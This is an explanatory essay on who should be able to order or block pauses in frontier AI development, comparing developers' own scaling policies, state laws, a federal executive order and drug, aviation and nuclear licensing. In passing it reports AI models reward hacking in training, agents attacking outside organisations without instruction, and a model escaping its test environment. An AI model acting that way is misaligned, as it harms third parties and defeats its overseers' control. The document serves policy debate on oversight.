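# Who should hold veto power over AI safety pauses: firms, licensing authorities or legislatures

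## What an AI pause is and who can order or block one today

An AI pause is a temporary halt or restriction, for safety reasons, on training a frontier model, releasing it, or using it inside the company that built it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Only a few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. American statutes call such companies frontier developers.

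California law defines the danger that might justify a pause, and New York and Illinois use almost the same words. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

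More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for an international capacity to pace automated AI development, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Agreeing to slow down does not settle who may order a halt or who may block one.

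It also leaves open what would halt. A pause in training, the computation that gives a model its abilities, keeps a dangerous ability from coming into existence. A pause on release keeps the model from customers and the public, but the developer still has it. A pause on internal use limits what the company's own staff and software agents do with the model. A company can truthfully announce a pause on release or internal use while it keeps improving the model. By Perez's account, all three kinds of pause happened in 2026. Anthropic rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview in February after it found reward hacking, in which a model collects training rewards without doing the task as intended. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's most serious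 level of hacking ability. It paused internal activities that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

### Stopping, blocking and the default

A "veto" over AI pauses can mean either stopping power, the legal or practical ability to impose a pause, or blocking power, the ability to prevent or end one. A company that shelves its own model exercises stopping power, and a company that refuses a government's request to shelve it exercises blocking power. Political scientists use the related term "veto point" for a person or body whose agreement a decision needs.

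A government with the legal authority to restrict an AI model may not fully control how far the restriction reaches in practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The effect of a veto depends on the default, meaning what happens if nobody decides. Suppose that on a Friday an outside evaluator warns a government agency that a model due out on Monday can help an amateur make a pathogen. The agency's staff disagree about the warning and still haven't decided by Monday. If the developer needs a licence to release the model, it stays unreleased, but if no licence is needed and the agency can only issue an emergency order, the model goes out.

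The effect of adding a veto also depends on the default. If an agency needs a second body's consent to issue an emergency order, pauses become rarer, because either body can let the model through by doing nothing. If a licence needs that second consent, pauses become more common. A proposal for a veto is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the default.

Hardware, as well as statute, can set the default. Perez discusses proposals for processors that work only while a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their authorisation, so a model stops running unless somebody acts. This still leaves the question of who can order or block a pause, because someone must decide whether to renew and on what evidence.

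### Who holds which power now

Five kinds of holder come up in the debate. The table gives their position in the United States in December 2026.

| Candidate | Power to stop a model | Power to block a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can halt its own models at any stage | Can refuse any pause that rests on a request and not on a legal order |
| Licensing authority | None: no such body exists for frontier models | None |
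| Legislature | Can ban or suspend by statute, or give an agency the power | Can repeal or narrow an agency's powers; Congress can also displace state law |
| Court | Can issue an injunction if someone brings a case under existing law | Can suspend or set aside an unlawful government order |
| President or governor | Can direct agencies to use powers they already have, such as export controls | Can veto a bill, or tell agencies under their direction to hold back |

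The developer has the most immediate power of the five because it runs the model, and it doesn't need a law to grant that power. Where no rule requires a pause, any pause needs the developer's consent. In the GPT-5.6 delay, for example, OpenAI complied under protest. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements between the companies and a federal AI office, so OpenAI formally had the power to block the delay and did not use it. It may not have felt free to refuse, however, since a rival had received a binding directive two weeks earlier.

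### The federal position

No federal statute gives anyone the power to stop AI models (Perez, October 2026). Bills that would create such a power include the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if a catastrophic risk were imminent. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The executive branch instead has a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release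 to other trusted partners. The order does not oblige any developer to take part, and it gives officials no power to hold the model back after the 30 days.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It does not prohibit creating such a requirement under other authority. Section 5(a) preserves the authority that other laws already give to agencies. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, issued ten days after the signing, was an export-control measure, not one taken under the order.

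The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the cybersecurity provisions as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. It also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in an October 2023 order, which a new administration rescinded on 20 January 2025. The sitting president can end a scheme that rests on an executive order.

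### The state laws

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main duties in SB 315 do not apply until 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the result a de facto national compliance standard.

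The standard mainly requires disclosure. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company chooses the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

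All three statutes define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a new model that it uses only internally. Large developers must instead send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, which the state must agree to in New York and Illinois.

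New York and Illinois shorten the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties. Neither the auditor nor the agencies that receive incident reports have the power to delay a release. Perez observes that the California and New York statutes don't specify what the recipient should do with an incident report.

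These laws could compel a pause only by holding a developer to its own promises. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that has promised to hold back any model above a certain threshold breaks the law if it releases one anyway. But the company writes the promise itself and may change it, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum first fine is also only 0.2% of the revenue at which the duty begins, so it is unlikely to determine whether a company releases a flagship model.

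New York and Illinois also have a requirement that resembles a licence. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, main owners and contact people. The Illinois act gives the agency no ground for rejecting a statement because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

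The laws are light partly because governors objected to heavier ones. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down both training and the finished model. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". In New York, Governor Hochul complained that the RAISE Act as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with SB 53.

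### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies to see whether other countries have gone further. An instrument qualified if its core task was to govern AI systems or services. Technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks also qualified. Perez excluded laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that prohibit a particular output, such as deepfakes. Perez acknowledges that the list is probably not exhaustive.

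Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement to stop, which Perez defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the capacity to halt. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Vietnam's agencies may require a developer to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. California's act, which is separate from SB 53, concerns labels. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made.

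"Seven of forty" understates how common legal powers to halt a model are. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and twelve more are international texts, technical standards and corporate or voluntary commitments, most of which are not binding. The seven make up nearly half of the remaining fifteen, which are national and regional instruments. The list omits Illinois's SB 315, but that law contains no power to halt a model, so including it would not have raised the count. The survey also covers only AI-specific law, so it misses general powers like the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

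The more robust finding concerns what the seven leave out. None of them targets the training of a model. In Perez's table of provisions, the only entries that target development are voluntary: Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks, and commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Only one binding provision, in the EU's AI Act, applies to general-purpose models as such. None of the seven covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployed system runs on, and none provides for a halt at several of these places at once, although an AI agent that loses one tool or server may carry on through another. Nor does any of them specify who may end a pause and return a system to service, or on what evidence.

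## The case for leaving the decision with developers

A developer can learn that a model is dangerous before anyone else does. Its staff run the tests and control the computers, so they can halt a training run within hours of a bad result. An outside agency first has to hear about the problem, and California allows a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. The agency then has to judge the evidence about a system that someone else built and tested. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

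Developers are also better placed to know which tests still work. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests for dangerous abilities in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to pre-approve them. A regulator that writes tests into a rule faces the same problem and usually takes longer to amend them.

Officials outside the developer can also stop more than they intend. The Commerce Department's June order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it caused every user to lose access to the two Anthropic models.

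Stopping a useful model also creates security risks. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour. Defenders therefore need the strongest models to find the holes in their systems first, and a pause gives attackers time to catch up. Londoño adds that a pause would delay medical advances, such as AI-designed viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that an American pause would not take away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese hackers have already used tools of this kind against Taiwanese government websites.

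The argument about defenders is stronger against a halt in training than against a pause on general release, because a developer can give a finished model to security teams while keeping it from the public.

Most of this case supports letting developers halt their own models, a power they would keep even if an agency had it too. A developer's speed and inside knowledge are reasons to let it halt its model at any time, but not to let it refuse when someone else has good grounds for a halt. Giving developers the power to refuse requires the further claim that outsiders would stop too many useful models, and that this would do more harm than the dangerous releases those outsiders would prevent.

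### How a company's own pause rule works

The leading developers have written rules for using their power to pause. These rules set thresholds for dangerous abilities, describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a threshold, and assign someone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in the version that took effect on 8 July. Two cover models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and models that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. Another covers models with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers models that can automate the work of large research teams, including research on AI.

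The research threshold shows how much judgement a rule of this kind involves. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI advances as much in one year as it previously would have in two and automated research is a plausible main cause. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the second test would require about that much in a single year.

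In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate level. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define. In February, it wrote on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) that concluding a model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. Even with better access to a model, a developer cannot always tell clearly whether it has crossed a threshold.

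For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to guard against known weapons with filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass them, and protection against theft of the model. At the research threshold, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

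The decision then goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft a "Risk Report", which the company publishes every three to six months. A significantly more capable public model needs its own analysis in between.
2. Other staff criticise the draft.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.
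4. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models already create much of the risk. Outside reviewers must examine a report on a model past the research threshold if the public version leaves out important information. They have 30 days to comment, but the policy does not require the company to wait for their comments. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. These checks make it harder to hide a bad decision, but nobody outside the company's governance can reverse one.

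Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. State law can penalise a developer for breaking its published safety framework, but Anthropic handles those legal requirements in separate documents, so a promise in the policy is not automatically a legal duty.

Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong safety case or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but the policy contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is greatest.

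Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" danger level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

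The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company's governance bodies review it before general release. For some abilities, the same process applies to large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework is voluntary and leaves the final decision inside the company.

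### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's rule used to be stricter. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised in the policy's first version, in 2023, to pause development and release if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next danger level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

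On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause dangerous AI development. The company argued that the danger depends on every developer's conduct. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

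In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance. He still considered it a broken promise that people had relied on, and argued that it would make later agreements between companies and governments harder. Anthropic had also broken an earlier promise, made in 2023, to define the safeguards for its fourth danger level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without fully meeting that commitment, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original text, and that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

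Anthropic may well be right about the effect of pausing alone. If so, this weakens the case for leaving the decision with developers, because a careful company may continue past a point where it would rather stop. The episode also shows how little protects a voluntary rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, without needing anyone outside to agree. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to doing so.

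### Why companies continue when both would rather pause

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each follow their own interest and both end up worse off. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to pause for a month. The illustrative numbers below show how good each company considers each outcome, counting both its market position and the danger, with A's number first.

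| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever the other does, each does better by continuing, so both continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Seeing that B has paused doesn't change A's choice in a single month, since A still gets 4 by cheating and 3 by pausing. Verification helps over a longer period because it lets each company make its pause conditional on the other's. Suppose the companies agree to pause for 12 months, and each will resume as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. Keeping the agreement for the year is worth 12 × 3 = 36, while cheating from the start without being discovered is worth 12 × 4 = 48. If the other company takes *d* months to discover the cheating,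 the cheater gets 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterwards, for a total of 4*d* + (12 − *d*) = 12 + 3*d*. On these numbers, cheating from the start is worth less than keeping the agreement if the other company discovers it in under eight months.

According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026, but an audit established its wider significance only in July. The delay was about two months, even though the company had full access to its own systems. An outsider could need longer to discover a problem at a company that wants to hide it.

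Verification is less effective if the pause has a fixed end date, because a company can start cheating too late to be caught in time. It also fails if a short period of cheating gives a permanent lead, which could happen once models do much of the work of improving their successors. A penalty avoids both problems if it is certain and large enough. A 2-point penalty for continuing lowers a company's payoff from 4 to 2 if its rival pauses, and from 1 to −1 if its rival continues. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does. But neither company can impose this penalty on the other, so it has to come from someone with authority over both.

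The table also assumes that a company would rather continue while its rival pauses than have both pause. A company that takes the danger seriously enough may prefer that both pause. If the 4 in the table becomes a 2 to reflect this, each company prefers to pause when it is confident that the other will, and verification is enough without a penalty. Much of the disagreement over voluntary pauses is about which of these two games the companies are playing. Their public statements fit the second game better, but their decisions to continue fit both, because in either game a company that expects its rival to continue does better by continuing too.

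### From the July petition to the September accord

The companies' employees and leaders spent the summer and autumn of 2026 looking for a way to slow down together. "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July statement, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The statement did not commit any company to slowing down.

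In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being told to. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, rather than halting training.

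Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would take in "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with employee-like access, who would check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In terms of the payoff table, embedded evaluators shorten the time needed to discover cheating, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

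The other chief executives agreed with the direction more than with the details. Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Amodei had asked for government support because some forms of coordination could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the frontier. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

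Governments were less willing to slow down. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

In late September, Anthropic and several other leading companies signed a voluntary agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as the companies' commitment to police their own models. Amodei has written that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Such steps could make a joint pause easier to verify, but because the accord is voluntary, a company could still refuse to join one.

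### Anthropic's pause in November

Two months later Anthropic paused on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up. It had also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and moved technical staff to safety and security work in the meantime. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to help with research on their successors. Amodei called the training delay a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, and said the delays were costly.

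Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. Both cases count against the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, but they do not show that a company could sustain a long one. Both training delays lasted weeks, and a leading company can give up a few weeks more easily than one that is behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race. The harder case is the one Anthropic described in February, in which a careful company stops for as long as safety requires while less careful rivals pass it.

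### The powers developers say they would accept

Developers can answer the charge that they want to regulate themselves by pointing out that the leading ones have asked for outside oversight. In its policy, Anthropic describes the best arrangement as one in which third parties decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. It adds that the rules should spare smaller companies unnecessary burdens and that countries should harmonise their standards. Anthropic has also argued that government should have the authority to intervene in the deployment of models that pose significant risks. Altman has welcomed a federal framework with consistent requirements.

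In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He went beyond the September accord by calling for risk assessments to include models that companies use only internally and for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Amodei still called a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes that safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

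Developers accept that the government may have the power to stop them if the law defines when officials can use it and on what evidence. A clear law would also protect companies from the kind of informal pressure that delayed GPT-5.6 in June. The demand is reasonable, but in making it developers give up the claim that they alone should decide. The remaining dispute is over how narrow the powers should be, and companies have an interest in the answer. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and for that reason objects to letting the industry police itself. A limit that slowed every company equally would also help preserve the leader's position.

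### What companies could disclose about who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test that a company could meet before any law passes. They want every developer to answer three questions in public. First, who inside the company can stop a model, and who is accountable for the decision to go ahead? Second, who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? Third, what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

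To count as an answer under the proposal, a reply must name a person, give the date the arrangement takes effect, and include a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that there hasn't been one. The company would publish a "governance map" showing who holds each power and who can override it. It would also publish how long each new model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for which checks must finish before the next major step.

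Anthropic's policy meets part of this standard. It assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and has a clear effective date, but it identifies the officer only by title and does not include the number of decisions challenged or changed. It also provides for outside reviewers who can publish criticism. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described giving anyone outside the company the power to stop anything.

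Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish lacks a supervisor's powers. A bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, up to freezing a product. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from a pooled fund and give them contractual authority to halt large training runs, releases above a stated capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside isolated test systems. The contract would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so no company would have to bind itself first.

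The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogy, drawn from fifty older mechanisms such as quarantine, bank supervision and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that neither these precedents nor the theory they cite proves that the measures would work for AI. They also acknowledge that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. Publishing a governance map would place little burden on a company and reveal nothing about its models' abilities. The contract is harder to rely on, because a company facing a stop that threatened years of work could withdraw or move the project to another jurisdiction. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore expect lasting oversight to need licensing, compulsory reporting and legal sanctions.

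## The case for a licensing authority

A licensing authority would take the final decision away from the developer. Under approval regulation, a company must satisfy a public agency that its model is safe enough before it can proceed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this idea to training a model, publishing its weights, and selling access to it through an API. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. An API lets customers use the model online while it stays on the developer's computers.

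### What the authority would examine at each stage

Before a large training run there is no model to test, so the authority would have to judge the developer's plan. It would ask how much computing power the developer will use, which abilities it expects the model to have, how it will test for them during training, and how it will protect the weights from theft. Mark and Scher want the developer to present its safety case before development starts. They also borrow built-in accident prevention from nuclear licensing, such as disconnecting the computers from outside networks. Refusing permission at this stage prevents the most harm, but the authority has to rely on a forecast.

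When the developer wants to use a finished model internally, the authority can test the model itself. It would check which networks and tools the model can reach, how much research it does unsupervised, and who monitors it. Mark and Scher leave internal use off their list, which looks like a gap after the incidents of summer 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. A licence required only at release would have come too late to prevent this or the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

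At release, the authority would review the tests for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the model's safeguards. If a problem later appeared in a model offered through an API, the authority could order the developer to switch it off. But a developer can't recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards, so the authority would have to judge an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards.

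### What the drug, aviation and nuclear regulators can stop

Mark and Scher use three American agencies as models: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each can refuse permission beforehand and revoke it later.

| Regulator | What it may refuse | What it may suspend or revoke |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Approval to sell a new drug; it can also put a human trial on hold | Approval to sell, after offering the company a hearing; the health secretary can suspend approval at once if the hazard is imminent |
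| FAA | Certificates for an aircraft's design, for its manufacture and for each finished aircraft | Any of these certificates, with immediate effect in an emergency; the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board |
| NRC | A permit to build a reactor or a licence to run one | Either, with immediate effect if public safety requires it |

Under US drug law, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An AI statute could set similar rules, so that a developer could start a training run unless the agency objected but could not release the model until the agency approved it.

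Stopping a product is usually harder once people are using it. The FDA took from 2020 to 2023 to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, over its maker's opposition, and the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after two crashes. Both cases support checking products before release.

The comparison with drug and aircraft licensing is weakest on measurement. Researchers can count the patients who recover in a drug trial, and engineers can load a wing until it breaks. There is no accepted test for loss of control over an AI system, as Khan points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. An AI licensing authority would have to develop its measures while already deciding cases.

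### Who bears the burden of proof

Developers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, as OpenAI found with Astra. That uncertainty is also the best reason for a licence. A licensing authority can hold a model back when its safety is in doubt, whereas the model can go ahead if the decision belongs to the developer or if an agency must prove danger before it can issue an emergency order.

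The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a model's risks, because the company that profits from the model controls most of the evidence about it. If an agency has to prove danger, the company has a reason not to test thoroughly for risks, whereas a company that has to prove safety must run the tests and show the results.

Licensing would also ease the prisoner's dilemma between developers, because a developer that waits does not fall behind if the same authority holds its rival to the same standard. It would not restrain rivals in countries without a licensing authority.

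An agency would see the tests and incidents of every developer, while each company sees mainly its own. It could also draw on classified intelligence and government weapons experts. A statutory agency is also harder to abolish than a company's policy is to rewrite. Mark and Scher add that governments tend to create such agencies only after a disaster, as the United States did with the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They doubt a society could recover in the same way from losing control of a system more capable than people.

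A licensing authority will sometimes refuse a safe model. Officials have a reason to err towards refusal, because the public blames them if a model they approved causes a disaster but rarely notices when a benefit arrives a year late. Requiring a licence is therefore easier to defend for a model with a new level of dangerous ability than for a routine update.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

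On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law. The company argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules. The plan would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, before public release. This requirement would begin once CAISI had the staff and equipment.

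Despite its title, the blueprint leaves the final decision on releasing each model with the company. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response before deciding. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan agrees that an evaluator without the power to withhold permission amounts to a well-funded government testing team plus a duty to disclose. Khan thinks disclosure and later liability can work for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, since a lawsuit cannot undo one.

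The deadline weakens the check further when the agency is busy. Suppose that five developers each release four major models a year, and that CAISI has two teams that each take six weeks to evaluate a model. The teams can finish about 17 of the 20 evaluations each year. Under OpenAI's rule, the other three models are released without a finished evaluation, while under a licence they wait in a queue that grows by three every year. Khan suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline leads to a time-limited extension.

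Under the blueprint, Congress would also displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI's methods existed, the state rules would disappear without a working replacement. Anthropic differed on the evaluator's powers eight days later, proposing a testing regime modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail.

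### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act, the only binding law in Perez's survey that covers general-purpose models as such, does not require developers to get a licence. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that developers must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. They do not need its permission to train or release one.

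The Commission acts through its AI Office and usually starts by asking for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. An alert from a scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and at least a simple majority must support an alert. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer gives its own employees, including access to the weights, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

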